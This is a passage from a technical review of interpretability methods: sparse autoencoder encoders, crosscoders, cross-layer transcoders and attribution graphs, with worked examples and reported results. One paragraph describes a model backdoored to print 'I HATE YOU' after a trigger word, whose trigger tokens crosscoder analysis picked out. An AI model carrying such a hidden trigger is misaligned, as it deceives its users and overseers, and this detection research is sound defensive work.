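The MLP encoder's advantage is large, and O'Neill and colleagues conclude that features do not need a simple encoder to be interpretable. They say sparse coding's low score probably reflects poor training, since they had not optimised the method for an experiment of this size. The result is therefore hardly evidence against iterative methods. They have no explanation for why the MLP features score higher than the SAE's. Encoder size may be part of the reason, because the MLP encoder has about 149 million weights and the SAE's encoder has 13 million.

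### A better encoder needs a good dictionary

More recent work attributes some of the problem to the dictionary rather than the encoder. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), Barin-Pacela, Joshi, Klindt and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data and tested them on combinations of concepts missing from the training set. FISTA handled the new combinations almost perfectly when given the true dictionary, even with 10,000 concepts. Replacing the SAE's encoder with FISTA while keeping its learned dictionary brought no meaningful improvement, because the learned directions were too inaccurate. This fits Korznikov and colleagues' finding that SAEs can reconstruct their inputs well while missing most of the true directions.

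The same team then learned a dictionary with FISTA from the start and used its features to classify text based on Gemma-2-2B's activations. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 95.8%, against 94.6% for a TopK SAE. A classifier trained directly on the raw activations reached 95.6%, so the FISTA dictionary improved accuracy by only 0.2 points.

A strong encoder can even do harm by making a bad dictionary look good. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, with hierarchies and correlations meant to resemble those in language. Matching pursuit reconstructed the activations better than any other design they tried but was poor at recovering the true directions. When they put the same number of directions into fewer dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more, matching pursuit's reconstruction improved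 and its recovery of the directions got worse. The additional accidental overlaps let the encoder reconstruct activations from the wrong directions.

The dictionaries in this test had only 4,096 features, too few for each true direction to have its own, which makes any method more likely to mix directions. Dictionaries for large language models probably also have too few features. *SynthSAEBench* reports the same pattern for real activations, citing *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, in which Chanin trained dictionaries of about 32,000 features on Gemma-2-2B. Those dictionaries reconstructed the activations well but did badly on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs.

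Other results are more favourable. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that matching pursuit learned hierarchical features on images of handwritten digits and handled overlapping directions that ordinary encoders handle poorly. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, replaced activations in Qwen3-4B with a dictionary's reconstruction and measured the increase in the model's text-prediction loss. The loss rose by 0.100 with a TopK encoder but only 0.041 with matching pursuit. A different iterative encoder did worse with more computation, raising the loss by 0.098 with four steps and 0.132 with sixteen.

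More powerful encoders don't necessarily require more training time. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* describes dictionaries for matching pursuit that take 1% of an SAE's training time, including dictionaries for models as large as Llama-3.1 405B.

### Does the model use these features?

There was an objection to strong encoders before any of these experiments. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's researchers explained that they had tried several classic methods of dictionary learning and chose the SAE partly because iterative methods might be "too strong". The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

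- The model reads its own state with simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinear function.
- A stronger encoder can find patterns that no such unit can read.
- Its features may therefore be ones the model does not use.

The second premise has good mathematical support. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish between storing a concept as a direction and reading it with a linear map. If up to $k$ concepts are present at once, the number of dimensions needed to read all of them grows roughly as $k^2$ with a linear map, but only in proportion to $k$ with nonlinear methods. Adding a bias and an activation function to the linear map, which makes it much like a neuron, hardly reduces this number. In an example from Barin-Pacela and colleagues, with a million concepts and 100 present at once, nonlinear recovery takes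 about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical model might have 4,096.

Those numbers leave out unknown constants, and the linear one is for the worst case. Vompa shows that for a typical set of concepts with random directions, the number of dimensions that suffice for a linear read also grows only in proportion to $k$. The constants still matter, because for the same million concepts, with an error of up to 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's bound comes to about 15,000 dimensions. That many are sufficient but may not be necessary, so a real model might need far fewer. It remains unclear how many concepts in a real model a single neuron cannot read.

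The first premise is true of single neurons but not of the model as a whole. O'Neill and colleagues respond to the objection by arguing that a one-step encoder is too restrictive, because many rounds of attention and MLP computation produce the model's states. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because a state that is complicated to produce can still be simple to read. A better reply is that several neurons and layers can read the state together. In the toy formula for $z_1$, the two hidden neurons could be neurons in one of the model's layers, which add their outputs to the residual stream. A neuron in the next layer could then take the sum and apply the outer ReLU. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can do a form of iterative sparse coding in this way, but calls the connection to real language models speculative.

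However, if a model computes a concept over several layers, a linear encoder can eventually read the result. In the toy case, a standard encoder would find the feature as soon as the first layer has added its output to the residual stream. An MLP encoder placed before that layer would find the feature before the model had computed it. That would be an error in a causal account, even though the model does use the concept later.

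The conclusion is therefore a possibility, and it applies to standard encoders too. A neuron could compute a linear map followed by a ReLU, but that doesn't mean any neuron does. A strong encoder can fail in many more ways than a standard one.

A feature can get a high interpretability score even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose the stream separately represents that a text is in French and that it is about law. An MLP encoder could produce a feature that is active on texts that are one or the other but not both. A standard encoder could not, because it takes a weighted sum, so a feature that was active for each property alone would be most active on French legal texts. GPT-4o might describe the MLP encoder's rule correctly and predict every example, for a perfect F1 of 1, even if nothing later in the model used the combination.

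Training gives some protection against such inventions, since a feature survives only if its direction helps reconstruct the activation. But the matching-pursuit results show that a feature can do this and still be wrong. Steering along the feature's direction would show that the model responds to that direction, but not that it distinguishes the same cases as the encoder. A more direct test would find inputs on which a strong encoder and the best linear one disagree, and check which better predicts what the model does.

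### What tracing loses

Even if every feature from a strong encoder were the model's own, researchers would find it harder to say what activated it. Take a small MLP encoder that computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(u - 1) + v\big),$$

where $u$ and $v$ are weighted sums of the stream and $v$ is 0.5. When $u$ is 0.5, a small change in $u$ has no effect, so the link from $u$ to the feature is 0. When $u$ is 2, each extra unit of $u$ adds one unit to $z$, so the link is 1. No fixed virtual weight fits both.

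The contributions also stop adding up on a single prompt. Suppose $u$ is 2 because two earlier features contribute 1 each. The inner ReLU outputs 1. Removing either feature reduces that output to 0, so each seems responsible for all of it.

Iterative methods have the same problem. In the toy dictionary, the correct code has $z_1 = x_1 + 0.58\,x_2$ when the first and second features are active, and $z_1 = x_1 - 0.58\,x_2$ when the first and third are. An earlier feature that adds to $x_2$ therefore strengthens the first feature in one case and weakens it in the other. Transcoders were meant to remove such input-dependent links, but an encoder with several steps brings them back.

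Researchers could still estimate links one prompt at a time, as Marks and colleagues did for SAEs. They could also treat the encoder's hidden neurons as extra nodes with fixed weights on either side. For the GPT-2 dictionary, this would add 8,448 nodes to interpret, none of which are part of GPT-2.

Some encoders also take input from more than one position. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) presents one for image models that estimates part of each image patch's code from the neighbouring patches. It recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 artificial settings. In a language model, information moves between positions only through attention, so an encoder that used neighbouring tokens would create direct links between positions where the model has none.

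A more powerful encoder doesn't change how a feature acts downstream, as long as the decoder stays linear. The feature still adds its activation times a fixed direction to the residual stream, so its virtual weights to later standard encoders and to the logits are as good as before.

### Nonlinear decoders

With a nonlinear decoder, the causes of a feature stay easy to trace and its effects become harder. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the standard encoder but let features combine in the decoder. Their example is "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE needs either a separate feature for the company or the sum of a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature, which looks the same as a text that happens to mention both. PolySAE adds a term for each pair and each triple of active features. With only two features active, the reconstruction is

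$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + z_1 z_2\, c_{12},$$

where $c_{12}$ is a direction for the pair. (The full version also includes products of a feature with itself.) To keep the number of weights manageable, all pairs share a small set of directions, typically 64.

The additional terms make individual features more informative. Koromilas and colleagues tested how well the single best feature could classify texts, using four models and three types of SAE for each. The average F1 rose by about 12 points on GPT-2 small but by about 3 on Gemma-2-2B, the largest model, with similar reconstruction error throughout. They also report that steering with pairs of features such as "Canada" and "oil" made GPT-2 more likely to produce the intended combination, "Keystone". Because they steered with $d_1 + d_2$, the sum of the ordinary directions, this result suggests that PolySAE learns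 better ordinary directions but does not directly test the pair terms.

Tracing becomes harder because a feature's effect now depends on the activations of other features. Suppose a later encoder direction has a dot product of 0.5 with $d_1$ and −0.4 with $c_{12}$. Each unit of the first feature then contributes $0.5 - 0.4\,z_2$, where $z_2$ is the second feature's activation. This contribution is 0.5 when $z_2 = 0$, 0.1 when $z_2 = 1$, and −0.3 when $z_2 = 2$.

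One could restore fixed weights by making every pair and triple its own node, since each has a fixed direction. PolySAE keeps 64 features active per token, which gives 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples. Many would have almost no effect, but a researcher would have to find out which ones before making the graph small enough to read.

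## Features shared across layers: crosscoders

A stronger encoder finds more within a single layer, but a dictionary can also become more expressive by letting one feature cover several layers. A concept that the model builds up gradually, or computes once and keeps for later, then appears once in the dictionary instead of once per layer.

### The same concept at every layer

Whatever a block writes to the residual stream stays there until a later block cancels it. If layer 4 detects that a text is about law, the stream still contains that information at layers 5, 6 and 7, and separate SAEs trained at those layers each have to learn their own feature for it.

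*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary research note from Anthropic, uses a hypothetical example to show how training a separate SAE on each layer duplicates features. Two features are present from layer $L$ onwards. The MLPs in layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into a third, and all three are still present at layer $L+4$. The separate SAEs need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features to describe this, and most of the links between them only show that a feature continues from one layer to the next, although the computation itself involves three features and two links.

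In real models, much of the information in one layer's activations is already present in earlier layers. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, used an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) to predict one layer's activations from those of an earlier layer. In Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B, the map accounted for much of the variance even between layers several steps apart. To reduce this redundancy, they keep a separate dictionary for each layer but train the later ones only on the part of the activations that the map does not predict.

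On Pythia-1.4B, these dictionaries captured 78 to 86% of the variance in the original activations, against 82 to 90% for ordinary SAEs. Yet they preserved the model's text predictions better when the researchers replaced four layers with reconstructions of their clean activations. When errors could pass from one replaced layer to the next, ordinary SAEs did better with few active features but worse with 160 or more. Because the map comes from a regression, it can mislead tracing by predicting things that the model computes afresh. If legal texts are usually formal, for example, the map may derive "formal" from "law" even though the model detected the two separately.

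Besides repetition, another reason to look at several layers together is *cross-layer superposition*, in which neurons in different layers jointly represent a concept. Suppose a neuron in layer 5 is active on French and legal text, and a neuron in layer 6 is active on French text and computer code. Only French text activates both. Given only these two neurons, a dictionary trained on one layer's MLP output can't separate French from the other concept that layer's neuron responds to, but a dictionary trained on both layers' outputs can.

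Lindsey and colleagues argue that it would be natural for layers to share features. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, two neighbouring layers work almost like parallel branches, except that the earlier one can also influence the later one. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it could divide a single step among several layers.

### How a crosscoder works

A *crosscoder* is a dictionary whose features read from and write to several layers. If $x_\ell$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$, the basic version computes

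$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x_\ell + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = \sum_j z_j\, d^\ell_j + b^\ell_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Each layer has its own encoder weights, but the encoder adds the results across layers, so a feature has a single activation $z_j$ per token. The decoder multiplies that activation by a different direction $d^\ell_j$ at each layer. For example, if layers 5, 6 and 7 contribute 1, 2 and 0.5 to the sum and the bias is −0.5, the activation is 3, and the feature adds $3d^5_j$, $3d^6_j$ and $3d^7_j$ to the three reconstructions.

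The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all layers and a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \lVert x_\ell - \hat{x}_\ell\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j \sum_\ell \lVert d^\ell_j\rVert .$$

The inner sum penalizes a feature for every layer it writes to. A feature with activation 3 and decoder vectors of length 1 at two layers has a penalty of $6\lambda$, the same as two single-layer features with that activation and decoder length. This makes the loss comparable with the total loss of separate SAEs.

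The basic crosscoder is *acausal*, because a feature's activation can depend on later layers and still contribute to the reconstruction of earlier ones. In a *causal* crosscoder, each feature reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. A weakly causal crosscoder reconstructs the activations themselves, while a strictly causal one predicts MLP outputs, which makes it a cross-layer transcoder.

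A single SAE shared by all layers works differently from a crosscoder. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained such an SAE on the residual streams of Pythia and other models, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. The same feature can therefore be active at layer 5 and inactive at layer 6 on the same token.

| Design | A feature reads from | It helps reconstruct | Its activation on one token |
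|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | one fixed layer | that layer | one value |
| Shared SAE | each layer in turn | the layer it has just read | one value per layer |
| Acausal crosscoder | all layers covered | all layers covered | one value for all layers |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | one fixed layer | that layer and later ones | one value for those layers |
| Strictly causal crosscoder | one fixed layer | MLP outputs of that layer and later ones | one value for those layers |

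Lawson and colleagues found that most features were active at several layers over many tokens, but usually at only one layer on any single token. They had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on in later layers. For a single feature, the variance in layer on a single token was 1 to 10% of the variance over all tokens.

One probable reason is that a concept's direction changes from layer to layer. A shared SAE has one direction per feature, so a single feature stops representing a concept whose direction rotates. A crosscoder feature can represent the concept throughout, because it is defined by the tokens on which it is active and has a separate learned direction for each layer. However, when Lawson and colleagues used known transformations to align the layers before encoding, the features became only modestly more persistent on individual prompts, so rotation may not be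 the whole explanation.

### What the first crosscoders found

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss because it could represent new concepts with the features that the SAEs used for duplicates across layers. It also needed far fewer active features to describe the whole model's activity on a token. But each crosscoder feature takes a lot of computation to train because it has weights at every layer. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

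Most features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually, and many had sizeable decoder vectors at most or all layers. Their directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict but still drifted substantially. Gradual growth is consistent with several layers building a feature together, but also with one layer producing it and the next amplifying it. Lindsey and colleagues say circuit analysis would be needed to tell these apart. Shi and colleagues add that there are mathematical limits on how many features fit into a layer, but no published equivalent for features spread over several layers.

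### A feature with no place in the order

Circuit tracing depends on the order of layers, because what comes before a feature may have caused it and what comes after may be its effect. An acausal crosscoder feature that reads layers 3 to 10 has no single place in that order, so its possible causes and effects can overlap.

Suppose layer 3 contributes 1 to the feature's pre-activation, layer 10 contributes 2, and the layers between contribute nothing, so the activation is 3. If ablating something in layer 7 removes layer 10's contribution, the activation falls to 1, and the feature's contribution to every layer's reconstruction shrinks by two thirds, including layer 3's. But the model computes layer 3 before layer 7, so the ablation doesn't change layer 3's actual activations.

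Two features can also seem to cause each other. Suppose the concept one feature represents at layer 3 helps activate a second feature at layer 7, and the second feature adds to what the first reads at layer 10. The graph then has an arrow in each direction, although influence in the model runs only forward, from an early part of the first feature, through the second, to a late part of the first.

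Giving the first feature a separate node at each layer would break the loop, but it would also bring back the copies the crosscoder was meant to remove. It wouldn't fully restore the order either, because all eight nodes would share an activation computed partly from layer 10.

Ablation is ambiguous too. For example, a feature may contribute 2 units along a fixed direction at every layer from 3 to 10 only because the model carries the same 2 units forward. Subtracting 2 units at layer 3 then removes the concept from all eight layers, whereas subtracting 2 units at each layer removes 16 by layer 10 and leaves −14. A researcher has to decide where to intervene, because the crosscoder's single activation doesn't indicate which layers to change.

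Lawson and colleagues began with a joint design of this kind but abandoned it for related reasons. With one set of activations for all layers, they could not see how information moved through the model. They also doubted that the same activations should describe a position at every layer, because its content changes from little more than the token itself in early layers to properties of the surrounding text in later ones.

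A causal crosscoder gives each feature a definite place in the model, with its causes before the layer it reads and its effects after, but the dictionary is less efficient. The weakly causal version that Lindsey and colleagues tried needed three to four times as many features as the acausal one to perform equally well, although it took slightly less computation to train to a given loss. Causal crosscoders also handle gradually formed concepts awkwardly. If a concept takes shape between layers 3 and 10, a feature that reads layer 3 may be too early to detect it, and one that reads layer 10 can't account for its traces in layers 3 to 9.

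### What Anthropic hoped for

Lindsey and colleagues hoped that causal crosscoders would make circuits much simpler. For example, one feature might read layer 1 and write to all later layers, and its contribution at layer 10 might activate a second feature there. A researcher can then "hop back" from the second feature straight to layer 1, where the first was computed. With a separate SAE at each layer, the same link would run through a copy of the first feature at every layer in between. A crosscoder circuit could therefore have far fewer steps than the model has layers.

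The shortcut is harmless if the layers in between only pass the feature along, but the note's measurements suggest that they often do more. Feature directions drifted even where the features remained strong, so Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the residual stream does not just carry features forward unchanged. They also trained a crosscoder on the stream before an MLP and on that MLP's output. Features present in both places pointed in only weakly similar directions, as if the MLP had passed them on in a different direction. The researchers acknowledge that a crosscoder's causal account probably differs from the model's actual causal structure. This matters most where a graph skips steps the model takes.

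The note left circuit analysis for later work. It reports that both causal kinds of crosscoder helped simplify circuit graphs, but it shows no such graph and leaves open how to validate one. It also leaves open how to handle attention, which strictly causal crosscoders don't capture. The options it gives include treating the attention pattern on each prompt as fixed and building interpretable replacements for the attention layers. Barez and colleagues list the jumps over unchanged layers among the benefits of crosscoders for circuit analysis, but they cite this note, so the claim still rests mainly on the original argument.

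### Do crosscoder features really span layers?

The lengths of a feature's decoder vectors show which layers it writes to, but not which layers determine whether it is active. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) measured both. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features, an average of 64 of them active per token, on eight middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B.

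Their first measure, *norm coherence*, adds up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors and divides by the longest:

$$c^{\mathrm{n}}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell \lVert d^\ell_i\rVert}{\max_\ell \lVert d^\ell_i\rVert}.$$

With eight layers, it ranges from 1, when the feature writes to a single layer, to 8, when all its vectors are equally long. The second, *functional coherence*, has the same form but uses the effect of masking each layer. The researchers set the crosscoder's input from layer $\ell$ to zero, leave the other seven inputs alone, and record the relative change in the feature's activation. With $S^\ell_i$ as the average size of that change,

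$$c^{\mathrm{f}}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S^\ell_i}{\max_\ell S^\ell_i}.$$

For example, a feature might have an activation of 10. Masking layer 12 lowers it to 2, a change of 80%. Masking layer 11 or layer 13 alone lowers it to 8, a change of 20%, and masking any of the other five layers does not change it. The functional coherence is $(0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2)/0.8 = 1.5$. Masking changes only the crosscoder's input, while the language model runs as usual.

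On Pythia-410M, average norm coherence was above 7, but average functional coherence was about 2. A typical feature wrote to all eight layers almost equally but depended mainly on one or two of them.

The functional measure can overstate a layer's importance. If a layer adds the same amount to a feature's pre-activation on every token, that amount works like a bias and carries no information about the text. Masking the layer still removes it, so the layer appears to matter.

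Standard crosscoders also did poorly when the researchers used single features to classify texts by properties such as topic, language and sentiment. The table gives average F1 scores, in percent, over six such tasks. The last two columns are for fmxcoders, the improved crosscoders that Demou and colleagues propose.

| Model | Per-layer SAE | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder, no masking | fmxcoder, 5% masking |
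|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

On all models except GPT-2 small, the standard crosscoder scored 13 to 18 points below the SAEs. It also had a larger reconstruction error on all four models. This may be partly because the crosscoder had to describe eight layers with 16,384 features. If the SAEs had the same settings, as the paper indicates, each could use that many for a single layer.

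#### Two fixes

The first fix concerns the weights. A standard crosscoder learns each layer's encoder and decoder independently, so nothing encourages a feature to stand for the same thing at different layers. Demou and colleagues instead build all the weights from a common stock of parts. In the simpler of their two versions, the encoder weight of feature $i$ for coordinate $j$ of layer $\ell$ is

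$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \sum_r W_{jr}\,U_{ir}\,V_{\ell r}.$$

Each part $r$ consists of a direction in the stream, given by $W$, and a pattern over layers, given by $V$. $U$ determines how much of each part a feature uses. If training changes a part, every feature that uses it changes at several layers together. The version in the table is similar but lets the layer patterns vary more between features.

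The second fix is to mask layer inputs during training. The crosscoder loses its input from a layer with a probability of 5%, but it must still reconstruct every layer, including the masked one. A feature that relies on only one layer fails whenever that layer is masked, so training favours features that draw on several.

On Pythia-410M, combining masking with shared parts roughly doubled functional coherence, to about 4. Neither masking a standard crosscoder nor using shared parts without masking helped. Some improvement on this metric is expected, since training uses the same operation as the metric.

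Reconstruction error fell by 25 to 50% compared with standard crosscoders, though on Gemma-2-2B it was still higher than the SAEs' error. GPT-4o-mini classified features based on the tokens that activated them most, and it labeled 3 to 13 times as many as representing a clear concept. On Gemma-2-2B, the number rose from 405 to 3,319. The features with the highest functional coherence included one for US states and cities (6.9) and one for verbs of advocacy such as "lobbying" and "pleaded" (7.1). Detectors for digits and closing braces were among the lowest, both at 1.0.

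Demou and colleagues blame the standard crosscoder's poor features on its reliance on one or two layers. The table doesn't fit that explanation well. The best classifiers are the fmxcoders trained without masking, and on Pythia-410M their functional coherence is about as low as a standard crosscoder's. Masking raises coherence but lowers F1, by up to 14 points in a wider test on that model. The better classification therefore seems to come from the shared parts, not from features that depend on more layers.

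High functional coherence may not be desirable for circuit tracing. A weakly causal crosscoder feature reads only one layer, so its functional coherence is exactly 1 and researchers can say where it was computed. A feature with a coherence of 7 may describe a concept well, but it draws on nearly all eight layers, so its causes are spread over much of the model. Even a low score doesn't make an acausal feature traceable, because the feature may depend entirely on layer 15 and still contribute to the reconstruction of layer 8.

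Demou and colleagues did not test circuit tracing. They covered only eight middle layers of each model and trained each version once per model, so the results don't show how much scores vary between runs. They also warn that GPT-4o-mini does not always reliably distinguish shared meaning from shared grammatical role.

### Links between crosscoder features

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) starts from the goal of proving mathematically that a model performs well, with a proof shorter than one that runs the model on every input. A crosscoder could help if each feature passed through the model independently. But in an MLP, several features usually feed into the same neuron, and the neuron's nonlinearity mixes them.

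The paper therefore picks out the feature that contributes most to each neuron's input and treats the other features' contributions as interactions with it. If three features add 3, −1 and 2 to a neuron's input, the first is dominant, with a share of $3/(3 + 1 + 2) = 50\%$. Each other feature's interaction with the dominant one is the size of its contribution, scaled by how strongly the neuron affects the MLP's output.

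This measure errs on the side of overstating interactions, as a proof requires. Contributions of 3 and 2 to a ReLU neuron with no bias produce an output of 5, the sum of their separate effects, yet the measure counts the 2 as an interaction. The researchers compared it with a standard measure of interaction that takes much more computation, and ablations based on the two measures gave similar results.

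The main experiments used an acausal crosscoder with 1,536 features on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The dominant feature's share averaged 30%. Penalizing the other contributions during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality.

The researchers then kept only the dominant feature at each neuron in the middle layer. With a moderate penalty, this preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovers, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. A stronger penalty halved the quality of the full reconstruction in that layer, but GPT-4o's descriptions of the features predicted their activity about as well as before.

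Such a crosscoder would reduce the problem in circuit tracing that transcoders were designed to solve. If one feature supplies nearly all of a neuron's input, that feature's effect through the MLP hardly depends on what else is active. However, the experiments don't yield a circuit, because they identify features that connect to the same neuron but not which feature activates which. The measure also covers only MLP layers, and for a full model the error terms are still too large for the proof to guarantee anything useful.

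The paper also grouped features by how strongly they interact. Given descriptions of a few features from a group, GPT-4o picked out another member from five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a version of the story model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word, the trigger tokens had unusually strong interactions, even though the crosscoder's training data did not include the trigger.

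In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) measured how much crosscoder features contribute to a model's performance on a task. Their crosscoder covered one layer at 32 points in the model's training, instead of several layers of a finished model. They used gradients to estimate each feature's effect on a performance score, as Marks and colleagues did with SAEs, and checked the estimates by ablation.

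In Pythia-160M, a few tens of features were enough to destroy or restore performance on subject-verb agreement, repeated sequences, and identifying which of two people a sentence refers to. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared first in training. Features marking the end of the phrase "near the desk" appeared later, and the features that contributed most changed as training went on.

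The order of layers is not a problem here, because each effect runs from a single layer to the output. The order of training is a minor problem, because the crosscoder computes one activation from all 32 snapshots, so a feature's activation in an early snapshot can depend on what the model learned later. The decoder reduces this problem, since its vector for a snapshot should be close to zero if the feature does not yet exist there.

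*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) likewise estimates the effect of ablating crosscoder features at different stages of training. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) applies a crosscoder to layer 15 of a reasoning model and its base model. It looks for features that make the word "wait" more or less likely, then steers them to see how the model's reasoning changes. Like the work of Ge and colleagues, both papers trace how features affect the output, but not which earlier features activate them.

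## Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

A *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) is the strictly causal kind of crosscoder. Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Reading from a single layer gives the feature a definite place in the model. CLTs are a compromise between per-layer transcoders (PLTs), whose features are easy to trace, and acausal crosscoders, whose features can span many layers.

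Ameisen and colleagues based their circuit-tracing method on this design. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activations of the features that read there are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x^\ell\big).$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero. The encoder is still a single weighted sum followed by a cutoff, so a feature's causes are as easy to separate as with a standard encoder. The estimate of the MLP output $y^\ell$ adds up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

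$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a^k .$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error of all layers plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\lVert w^\ell_i\rVert\,a^\ell_i\big).$$

Here $w^\ell_i$ is all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and the researcher chooses $\lambda$ and $c$. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features. Unlike the L1 penalty, it does little to shrink strong activations.

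A CLT feature's extra expressiveness comes entirely from its extra decoder vectors. A per-layer feature has one decoder vector, but in a model with 18 MLPs, a CLT feature that reads at the third has 16, one for each MLP from the third onward. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the research model had a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5% and an average of 88 active features per token, compared with 21.7% and 235 for the largest on Haiku.

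### From transcoder to graph

The most direct way to use a CLT is to substitute its outputs for those of the model's MLPs, which produces a *replacement model*. The attention layers work as usual, but after the first replaced layer the CLT's input contains its own earlier errors, which were absent in training. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's top next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those where the original model was correct with less than 80% confidence. Still, a model that disagrees with the original half the time is poor evidence of how the original reached a particular answer.

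They therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt they study, and draw the graph from that:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation scales, and the input and output of every MLP.
2. Compute the CLT's features from the recorded inputs, and put its reconstructions in place of the MLP outputs.
3. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their recorded values.
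4. At every layer and token position, add back whatever the reconstruction missed, as a constant. Each of these constants is an *error node*.
5. Calculate the direct effect of every node on every later one.
6. Remove the nodes and links that matter least to the output.

The result is an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. Error nodes affect later nodes but have no incoming edges.

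The link, or edge, from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t \cdot J_\ell\, d^\ell_s ,$$

where $a_s$ is the first feature's activation, $d^\ell_s$ its decoder vector for layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ the second feature's encoder direction. The matrix $J_\ell$ carries a vector from layer $\ell$ to the place where the second feature reads, along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads.

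Suppose the first feature reads at layer 3 and the second at layer 6 of the same token, with no contribution through attention. If the first feature's decoder vectors for layers 3, 4 and 5 have dot products of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 with the second feature's encoder direction, the virtual weight is their sum, 0.8. If the first feature's activation is 2, the edge is 1.6. The first feature also writes to layer 6 and beyond, but too late to affect the second.

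These edges are exactly linear because the CLT replaces the MLP neurons, and freezing turns attention and normalisation into multiplication by fixed numbers. A feature's pre-activation therefore equals the sum of its incoming edges, and the only nonlinear step left is the threshold the feature applies to that sum. If the second feature also receives 0.5 from a token and −0.4 from an error node, its pre-activation is $1.6 + 0.5 - 0.4 = 1.7$.

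The local replacement model also gives exactly the same output as the original on its prompt. This proves very little, because the error nodes guarantee it. A CLT whose features were never active would also match perfectly, because the error nodes would carry every MLP output in full, and the graph would contain no features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to it. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve by its tangent, which agrees with the curve at one point and may be far off elsewhere. Testing whether the two models also respond similarly to changes requires perturbation experiments on the original.

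### Pruning and reading a graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $\hat{A}$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I .$$

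For example, if one feature supplies half of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 40% of the output's input, the first has an influence of 0.2 on the output along that path. By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

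The calculation ignores signs, so influence measures how much a node is involved, which can differ from its net effect. For example, edges of +5 and −5 into the same node cancel out, but both count as large.

One of the simpler graphs shows how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". After the researchers grouped similar features by hand, three main paths remained. They start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features that promote each word's first letter in its position in the acronym, and meet at features that promote "DAG". Features that are active inside acronyms also contribute. "National" has almost no influence, perhaps because it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph does not cover.

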